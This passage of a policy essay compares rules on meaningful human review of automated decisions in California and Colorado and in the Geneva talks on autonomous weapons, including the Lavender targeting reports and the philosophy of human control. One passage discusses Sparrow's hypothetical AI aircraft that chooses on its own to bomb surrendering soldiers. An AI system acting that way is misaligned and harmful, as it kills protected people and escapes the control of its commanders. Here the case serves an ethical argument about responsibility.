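California defines human involvement in regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The regulations cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". As in the UK, a decision with real human involvement falls outside the rules.

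Under the definition, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision. They must also review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sets out the full definition in *A view from DC*, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes its opening.

The regulations were much broader when first proposed. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. That version could have covered a scoring tool even if a manager read every file. In February 2025, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the right to opt out had to be limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency published a modified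 text in May, and the board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency also removed from the risk assessment rules wording about evaluating the need for human involvement. The state's Office of Administrative Law later approved the package.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that changing "facilitate" to "replace" appeared to limit the right to opt out to decisions that fully replace a human's judgement. The definition of human involvement partly addresses this, because a manager who clicks "reject" without analysing anything does not count as involved. But the group is right that the scope shrank. If a tool strongly shapes a decision that a human has analysed, the person affected now has no right under these regulations to opt out.

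California's rules require less understanding of the system than the ICO's criteria do. A manager can know how to use a score, with green meaning "invite" and red meaning "probably not", without knowing the tool's weaknesses. But California requires reviewers to consider more evidence, since they must analyse other relevant information as well as the output. The requirement that reviewers have authority may be the most burdensome. The National Law Review predicts that relatively senior people will do the reviewing, and they are likely to have the least time for it.

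Only fairly large businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data have to comply. A business is covered if it meets any one of the thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as roughly 28 million dollars in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. If a covered business makes a significant decision without human involvement, it must give notice beforehand, explain on request how the system was used, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The opt-out or appeal requirement has exceptions, including one for hiring tools that assess only the ability to do the job and do not discriminate unlawfully.

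### Colorado: the human comes afterwards

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

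The act applies if the technology "materially influenced" a decision about, for example, a job, a loan, housing or public benefits, whether or not a human was involved. The output must have been more than a minimal factor in the decision and must have affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or by constraining the options. A manager's sign-off therefore doesn't exempt a decision. If a score contributed to a rejection, the employer has to give the applicant notice and, within 30 days of the decision, a plain explanation of the technology's role.

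The law requires a human only after that, and only if the applicant asks for "meaningful human review". Data protection law would call this human intervention, although the phrase sounds like the UK's meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider relevant, available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

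That last condition addresses automation bias more directly than anything in California's definition or the ICO's list. The act does not state how a reviewer could show that they met the condition.

The right is also heavily qualified, because the employer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company could argue that reviewing thousands of rejections is not. The applicant can't sue under the act to challenge that argument, because only the state attorney general can enforce the act, normally after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The act also doesn't cover software used to summarise information for a human reviewer, provided that the software produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Yet a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can harm the applicant as much as a low score.

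The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. A draft of 6 October 2026 contained a presumption that bears directly on sign-offs. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) explains that an output about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. The business can rebut this with contemporaneous evidence, such as an independent review of substantial information or a hard cut-off that it applied consistently.

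Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion independently, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and weakens the incentive to have a human review at all. The first part of the objection is correct, but agreement alone shows neither influence nor independence, so somebody has to bear the burden of proof. The draft places it on the business, which can keep notes of what its reviewers read, while the applicant sees only a rejection. The Amsterdam court placed a similar burden on Uber. A business that fails to rebut the presumption also loses little, since it may still use the tool as long as it meets the duties of notice, explanation and review.

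The act requires primary evidence, an understanding of the output, and a trained reviewer with authority to override. Crenshaw also maintains that it requires only such a reviewer, and that the draft rules on human review go too far. The draft does add procedure. The law firm Seyfarth says it would turn review into a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible.

### One rejected applicant

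A hypothetical applicant has spent eight years caring for a parent and now wants to return to work. The tool gives people with long employment gaps a low score and marks the application red. The employer is large enough for California's rules to apply. The manager has had training and can invite anyone to an interview.

If the manager glances at the red label and clicks "reject", the definitions lead to similar results. Under the ICO's criteria, the manager is not meaningfully involved because they do not consider the data. In California, the manager knows how to use the score and has authority, but analyses nothing, so there is no human involvement. In Colorado, the score materially influences the rejection. The remedies differ more. The UK applicant can demand human intervention, the Californian may get no appeal if the tool qualifies for the hiring exception, and the Coloradan gets a review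 if one is commercially reasonable.

Suppose the manager opens the tool's explanation, sees that the employment gap lowered the score, thinks about it for several minutes and agrees. The manager never opens the CV, which lists a qualification the applicant earned during those years. This could pass on a literal reading of the ICO's criteria, because the manager considered the factors on which the recommendation was based. It should fail in California, where the CV is surely "other relevant information". It would also fail in Colorado, because the CV is primary evidence and was available.

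If the manager reads everything and still rejects the applicant, the decision falls outside the UK and California rules, and the applicant has none of the rights those rules provide for automated decisions. In Colorado, the draft presumption would apply because the outcome matches the score, but the employer could rebut it with notes showing an independent review. Even if the manager reviewed everything carefully, the act still applies if the low score was one of the real reasons for the rejection.

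The British and Californian rules, like EU law, give a business a reason to pretend that its review is genuine. In Colorado, a business gains much less by pretending, but it also gains less by reviewing carefully before the decision.

### The cost of reading every file

The obvious objection to the ICO's standard is that it defeats the purpose of automation. Spending five minutes on each of 3,000 applicants would take a manager 250 hours, and employers buy scoring tools to avoid that work. The ICO concedes that these tools exist to reduce human labour and necessarily reduce human involvement.

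An employer does not have to ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate. It can instead accept that the decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards. Suppose that it rejects 2,700 people automatically and one in ten asks for a human to look again. At 15 minutes each, those reviews take about 68 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review everyone. The employer also no longer has to claim that a manager considered people whom the manager never looked at.

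This is a good answer in the UK, where the law now permits most solely automated decisions, but it is weaker in the EU, where an employer still needs an exception to use them. Even in the UK, if the tool uses sensitive data such as information about an applicant's health, the employer must either meet the conditions in Article 22B or have somebody genuinely review each case.

Safeguards also cost more money when they cover more decisions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that under Colorado's rules every notice brings a right to request human review and starts a 30-day clock. If this applied to routine operational matters as well as to rejections and dismissals, it wrote, requests would overwhelm any realistic compliance system and leave less time for people with serious complaints. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the duties to important decisions,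 and the act already excludes low-stakes and routine ones, but it gives little reason to exempt job rejections from review.

The ICO's reply works less well for applicants than for employers, because human intervention helps only applicants who ask for it, and the carer returning to work may not ask. Under present practice, though, that applicant often gets no real review and doesn't know it. The employer with the red, amber and green scores could lawfully let its manager keep reading the green applications and ignoring the red ones, provided that it told the applicants scored red that software had rejected them and gave them a way to challenge the decision.

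## Human control of weapons: the competing terms and the text agreed in Geneva

In war, human judgement has to come before the weapon takes effect, because people killed in a mistaken air strike cannot ask for a human review as a rejected job applicant can. Governments have debated what that judgement should involve since 2014, mainly at meetings in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, and they tend to agree on words that each can interpret in its own way.

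### Three phrases for the human role

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that in 2013 called for such control over every individual attack. By May 2014 the phrase had become a major theme of the UN talks, according to Horowitz and Scharre (2015). As in UK data protection law, the word "meaningful" is included because a person can be present without controlling anything.

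Of the phrases in use, "meaningful human control" would commit a state to the most. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a proposal from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would require states to ban weapons that select and engage (that is, attack) targets and that by their nature pose fundamental moral or legal problems. States would also have to maintain meaningful human control whenever they used any other system that selects and engages targets.

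The phrase caught on partly because it was vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say its "constructive ambiguity" lets governments talk without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also describe it as a placeholder that still needs content, so a government that endorsed it in 2014 had not promised anything specific.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement. "Control" suggests directing the weapon while it acts, but a commander can exercise judgement hours earlier. A ship's captain who decides that incoming missiles justify switching the defences to automatic has exercised judgement, even though nobody approves each interception.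 The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the US government told the other CCW states in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation.

The directive requires developers to test these weapons rigorously, and it requires senior Pentagon officials to approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field. But it is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and it creates no obligation to other states.

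"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a compromise from drafts that the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch wrote as chair of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The phrase includes "control", which campaigners wanted, while "context-appropriate" gives states much the same latitude as the American "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025. A state that accepts the phrase concedes that some control is necessary, but how much depends almost entirely on the measures that accompany the phrase.

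### The December 2025 draft, measure by measure

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December 2025, lists those measures. Their stated purpose is compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Under the draft, states "should" take the measures, but its prohibitions are absolute.

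A commander might send out drones to find and destroy artillery in a valley, and the drones would choose the individual guns.

The drones must operate under a responsible chain of command and control. Somebody in that chain has to assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of letting the drones identify, select and attack targets, and give due regard to ethical considerations. This rules out an attack for which no human made a legal assessment, but the person does not have to see each gun before a drone strikes it.

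Those responsible must also be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The commander therefore needs to know what the drones recognise as artillery and what else in the valley might resemble it, such as farm machinery. This is the draft's strictest requirement, because a separate provision prohibits any use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

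One way to control the effects is to restrict the scale of the operation, and the draft mentions limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system may carry out on its own. These limits keep the commander's assessment from going out of date. A valley with no civilians at dawn may contain a column of refugees by noon, so an assessment made at dawn might justify one hour of searching but not eight. If the drones may strike only four times, someone has to reassess the situation before a fifth attack. However, the draft contains no figures, so a state could claim to have set limits even if they were a month and a thousand square kilometres.

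States should also confine the system to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The Red Cross later asked the group to restore wording from an earlier draft, which had restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a house is a military objective only while fighters are using it. A drone that can identify the house may not detect that the fighters have left.

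Another measure requires that the system be unable to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. If the commander has approved attacks on artillery, the drones must not be able to add supply trucks as targets on their own. How much the measure restricts depends largely on the word "significantly", which the draft does not define.

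Finally, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the system in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone with a timer that shuts it down after an hour would satisfy this measure even if the commander saw the refugees arrive and could not call it back.

Under the draft, states should also train the people involved, give them interfaces they can understand and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", though it does not specify how. None of the measures requires a sign-off on each attack. One authorisation can cover many strikes, and human control then consists of what the commander knew at launch, the limits on the mission and perhaps the ability to stop it.

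### "Care", "control" and the order of the words

The group had two sessions left in 2026, in March and September. In March the United States proposed another phrase, "good faith human judgement and care". Care does not require control. In the valley, a commander who studied the maps, read the drones' test results and honestly expected no civilians has taken care, whether or not anyone can stop the drones afterwards. Pakistan objected to this reasoning in September. Its delegate called care a standard of conduct and capacity an ability to act, and warned that a diligent commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing".

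Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the chair was pressing for agreement. Under consensus rules, the easiest way to reach agreement is to remove whatever anyone dislikes. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) quotes Belgium's warning against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

In the final week, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate. Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest that a human must control the system continuously while it operates. Pakistan preferred the old order because "control" without "human" before it could mean control by a machine. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional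 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also wanted "human" attached to both "control" and "judgment".

The new draft allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that the weapon's use would comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation is always enough, although the law requires constant care and therefore a fresh assessment if circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination could replace control. A state could meet the requirement by concluding in good faith that a system would behave lawfully, even if it could not constrain what the system did next. Nigeria asked for wording to exclude "nominal or ineffective human involvement", the military equivalent of token review.

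Israel had the opposite worry, that the draft might require a human determination for every use. Its delegate argued that humans can also exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits and the planning of the mission. Ireland proposed that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore saw a practical difficulty with this, because air defences may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, but that a person must be able to apply the result of a judgement to the system at the point when the law requires that judgement.

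Norway's answer works for the drones in the valley, where there is time to recall them, but less well for the ship under missile attack, whose captain can do little more than decide when the defences are on and where they may fire. A single rule for both cases would either be too strict for the ship or require less control over the drones than is possible. This is the best argument for making the required control depend on context.

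### The text of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that work together and can find, choose and fatally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The report also keeps the inverted phrase, requiring "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law.

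The adopted text omits several provisions. The day before adoption, Chile expressed regret at the loss of two, which appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). One prohibited manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. The other was explainability, which had been listed with the requirements that systems be predictable, reliable and traceable.

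More had gone by the following week, when delegations discussed the adopted report at a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed what was now absent:

- legal reviews of systems that have been modified
- limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters
- the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations
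- the practical implementation of accountability

Panama added ethical considerations and some of the operational guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

The loss of the limit on mission parameters matters most for human control, because a commander's approval means little if the system can later change what the commander approved. States seem to have removed the limit in the final hours. A United Nations transcript shows Turkey still stating its understanding of that paragraph for the record late on the last day, before the adoption.

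### What five parties wanted

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call in August, in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC told the group that humanitarian law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. But it regards the measures on targets, time and area as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, whereas Israel and Canada see them as tools to choose from. It also asked the group to restore the limit on the number of attacks, which the chair's compromise wording had dropped.

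Austria also wants a treaty and holds that humans must always remain in control. It said the result was well below its expectations and complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. It still wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations, because it thought another round of discussion would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch came to a similar view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

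The United States praised the definition as flexible and clear, and called the paragraphs on control and human judgement a critical advance. It wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies, with states voluntarily exchanging information about their practice. It said the group had run out of time on some issues, including when states should review modified systems.

Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Its delegate called human control an important part of complying with the law, but said each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. On that view, a state that approves targets in bulk could call this its chosen form of control.

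Turkey joined the consensus on the stated understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposes treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. The consensus therefore settled little, since Austria accepted the same paragraphs as the start of a treaty.

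The Review Conference decided on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that the states left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Two weeks earlier, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, had judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition. Austria got a mandate to draft a text, but opponents of a treaty can still prevent that text from becoming one.

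### Where the definition stops

The September definition covers weapons that can complete an attack without an operator's intervention. If software identifies a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a pilot then drops the bomb, humans have intervened twice, so the definition does not seem to apply. According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, most definitions similarly cover systems that attack without a human directly steering or confirming each attack, so an officer's confirmation takes the system outside them.

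The definition sets no minimum standard for that intervention. An officer who clicks "approve" without opening the file has intervened, just like one who studies the surveillance footage for an hour. Under UK data protection law, a decision approved without opening the file would still be solely automated because the human involvement was not "meaningful", but the Geneva definition has no equivalent test.

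It does at least prevent one easy evasion. Before the adoption, the chair put on record that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", regardless of what it was designed for. If a drone's crew can switch off the setting that requires their approval, the drone can attack without them, so on the chair's reading it should count as an autonomous weapon even while the setting is on.

The chair also explained that if personnel identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have determined the group of targets themselves. If they tell the weapon to attack any tank it finds, the system decides which objects to attack and remains within the definition. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

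Target-proposing software might still come under the definition in another way. The December draft covered only "functionally integrated" components. Sari explains that this would have excluded, for example, a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The adopted text uses the looser phrase "operating together". The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it. Read literally, the new phrase could include sensors and analytical software merely because they can supply data to an autonomous weapon somewhere in the network.

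The same program could then fall outside the definition when its list goes to an officer and a pilot, but inside it when the list goes straight to drones that can attack unaided. EJIL: Talk! notes that states may not have intended such a wide scope. When the list goes to an officer and a pilot, the ordinary law of war still applies, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. But the new Geneva elements would probably not apply to that arrangement because they cover autonomous weapons, even though it depends most heavily on the quality of a sign-off.

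### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The best-known report of such an arrangement concerns the Israeli army's war in Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

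One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and handling dozens a day. The officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. At 20 seconds per target, one person working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days.

What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Abraham's sources said the main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whose phone use resembled a militant's or who had been given a militant's old phone. The detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch) for such men would be zero, however carefully the officer carried out the check.

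The sources also described an earlier human judgement. The army authorised broad use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had been marked wrongly. A commander can use a sample to estimate how many names are wrong, but not to identify which ones. Israel's argument in Geneva, that humans can exercise judgement through measures taken before use, is reasonable for a missile-defence system whose targets are missiles. It is much weaker for a list of named people, because someone could look into each of them before the strike.

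The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal criteria and the army's own rules.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender was, but only partly over what the officers did. An officer could report having barely examined the targets even if the rules required analysts to examine every one, just as Uber's written procedure did not show what its staff in Krakow had done. However, the figure of 20 seconds comes from one anonymous person's description of their own work at one stage of the war. Others may have taken longer, or another analyst may have investigated the target beforehand. The testimony is hard to dismiss because it is detailed and damaging to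 the people who gave it, but outsiders cannot establish how common the practice was without the army's records.

By March 2026, concern was growing about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Iran and the Gulf as well as Gaza. The American tool meant to give commanders new target options within seconds is part of the same trend. Speed alone does not make the approval worse, and an officer with more options might choose one that endangers fewer civilians.

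Problems arise if the number of approvals rises but the number of officers does not. Four officers working eight hours each, at half an hour per target, can review 64 targets a day. If software proposes 640 and the commander wants all of them reviewed, each target gets three minutes. The commander can find 36 more officers, accept the three minutes, or leave most of the proposals unused. In the middle of a war, accepting the three minutes will often look like the easiest choice.

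## Why human control of weapons is said to matter, and what would make it meaningful

A commander who accepts three minutes per target gives something up only if the officer's judgement was valuable. Amoroso and Tamburrini name three arguments for keeping humans in control: machines would break the laws of war, nobody would be accountable for what they did, and being killed by one violates human dignity. All three are contested. Wilson and colleagues cite a chapter by Eggert that raises problems with meaningful human control on all three points. They see the same problems in healthcare, finance and aviation. Each argument also requires something different of the person who signs, so an approval can meet the requirements of one but not another.

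### Would a machine break the law?

The law requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians (distinction) and to avoid excessive civilian harm (proportionality). According to the compliance argument, machines cannot make these judgements, so a weapon that attacks without a human to make them will sometimes attack unlawfully.

Most of the dispute is about what machines can do. Recognising a uniform is fairly easy, but distinguishing a civilian from one who appears to have joined the fighting is much harder. Proportionality has no unit that a programmer could use to compare the military value of destroying a radar station with the harm to the family living next to it.

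But this argument depends on the limits of technology, which change. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* points out that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires any means or method of warfare to comply with the existing rules. If a machine could one day tell fighters from civilians better than an exhausted soldier can, the argument would favour using the machine. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, ask those who want human control as an extra rule of war what problem it would solve if a weapon already met every existing legal requirement.

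One reply is that nobody can yet be sure how such weapons will behave. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* therefore proposes the stricter levels of human control as the default. Anyone who wants to relax them must justify doing so, and good test results could be enough for a narrow task such as shooting down missiles. Another reply, which may be right but is not about legal compliance, is that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement that a human ought to make, even if a machine would reach a lawful answer.

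If human control matters only because it helps ensure compliance with the law, a sign-off is useful only to the extent that it prevents unlawful attacks. One of the officers in the Lavender reporting described spending 20 seconds to confirm that a target is male, a check that prevents very few such attacks.

### Would anyone be responsible?

The best-known version of the responsibility argument is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). It starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. Sparrow then imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled their surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.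 A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If the weapon also learns from experience, it can make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

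Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer for its choices. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but the shell doesn't choose where it lands. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move us. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible, so using the weapon is unethical. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear responsibility themselves.

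The step about the officer is the easiest to attack. If tests have shown that a weapon sometimes fires on people who are surrendering, an officer who launches it near soldiers likely to surrender has made a culpable choice, regardless of how the weapon selects its targets. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help close the responsibility gap, but would still prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop.

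Sparrow anticipated part of this, replying that an army can always declare the officer responsible but then risks punishing someone for an act they could not control. His reply is strong when the machine does something nobody could have foreseen, but much weaker when the failure is known. Real cases can fall in between. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre give this as an example of the accountability gap.

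Sparrow concedes that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while. He expects armies to abandon the requirement eventually, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its operator. He also sees a version of the problem even when a human makes the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot may rely on a display where software has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot fires on a friendly aircraft because the software mislabelled it, we know who fired, but the decisive judgement came from the software.

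### Must a human weigh the life?

The dignity argument is that people have a worth that forbids treating them as mere objects, and that killing a person without any human weighing their life treats them as one. Under this argument, using autonomous weapons is wrong because they kill in this way, even if they never make a mistake and there is always somebody to blame. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose work Horowitz and Scharre discuss, derives a requirement of human control from the rights to dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. He wants a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

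Sparrow (2007) argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, we treat that enemy "like vermin", and that the dead person's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) links dignity to agency and choice. One could extend this by saying that a human who kills could have decided not to, while a machine that has matched a target to its instructions has no such decision to make.

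Critics answer that ordinary weapons raise the same objection. A gun crew shelling a position ten kilometres away doesn't weigh the life of each soldier in it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that the moral contrast between autonomous and widely accepted weapons is illusory. Sparrow can accept part of this, since he already condemns anti-personnel mines because nobody decides whom they kill, but few people who accept the dignity argument want to outlaw artillery.

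*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* takes the objection further, arguing that an autonomous weapon shows basic respect if, and only if, it acts as a responsible combatant would, which includes minimising incidental harm to non-combatants. The paper leaves open whether any weapon can do that. On this view, a victim has a claim to certain conduct, whether or not there is a mind behind it. A defender of the dignity argument will reply that indifference can also wrong a person, as when a judge reaches the correct verdict by tossing a coin.

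The argument seems most persuasive when the attacker has picked out a particular person. Nobody can weigh the life of every soldier under a barrage, but if a list contains a man's name and address, somebody could look at who he is before killing him. The argument also sets the highest standard for a sign-off. An officer who checks only that the target is male has not weighed the target's life, even if the man turns out to be a militant and the strike is lawful.

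### Tracking and tracing

None of these arguments includes an account of what control would consist of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to provide one using a theory from the philosophy of free will. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic can see the reason to go out into the street and help an injured stranger, but the phobia prevents them from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one decision-making process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

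They call one of these conditions tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if those reasons or facts were different. Suppose an officer relies on a sensor to detect children near a target. The sensor tracks their presence if it would report children when they were there and not when they weren't. For probabilistic systems, somebody has to decide how reliable is enough.

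A good record does not prove that a system relies on the right features. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident when it happens, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

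Both conditions can be applied to the 20-second approval. Imagine that the software marks a male teacher as a militant because he has been given a militant's old phone. For the process to track the reason for sparing civilians, some part of it has to respond to the fact that he is a civilian. The software has missed this and the officer checks only his sex, so the officer approves him as a target, just as they would a militant. The process does respond to one relevant fact, since the officer would reject a woman. Ten minutes would help only if the officer used the time to look for information that could change their decision.

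The officer may know that people will blame them, but they meet the tracing condition only if they are also in a position to understand how often the software is wrong and about whom. If a commander had studied the errors, understood what would follow and accepted responsibility, the whole operation would satisfy tracing even if the officer understood nothing. The officer's approval would then add nothing to tracing and very little to tracking.

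An awkward consequence of the theory is that if the commander has decided that one wrong name in ten is acceptable, the process responds rather well to the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. In their example, a commander seeking a military advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control and the commander as culpable for an unlawful attack. So control in their sense makes somebody answerable even when the attack is wrong. Whether the 20-second approval fails tracking depends on whose reasons are relevant, which the definition does not specify. If the laws of war decide this, the approval fails, because those laws make the teacher's civilian status decisive.

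Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each act. A ship's defences might fire at incoming missiles but hold fire when an airliner strays into range. They satisfy tracking because they respond to the captain's reasons, even though nobody approves each shot. If the captain also understands where the system fails and accepts responsibility for it, they satisfy tracing too. The Patriot system that shot down friendly aircraft failed the tracking condition because it did not distinguish them from enemy ones.

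People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. If driverless cars cope badly with cyclists, a city could keep the cars under control by putting the two in separate lanes. An army could confine a weapon to places without civilians. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers whether humans could use a kind of advance contract to authorise a weapon's actions in operations too fast for a person to follow.

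The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures, if properly followed, already provide enough control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that the procedures are enough, because requiring commanders to understand everything relevant to an attack does not ensure that they do. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its accuracy, whether it can operate lawfully in that location, how much supervision the mission needs, whether the staff could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could hack it and how well its operators are trained.

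### The pilot who never sees the target

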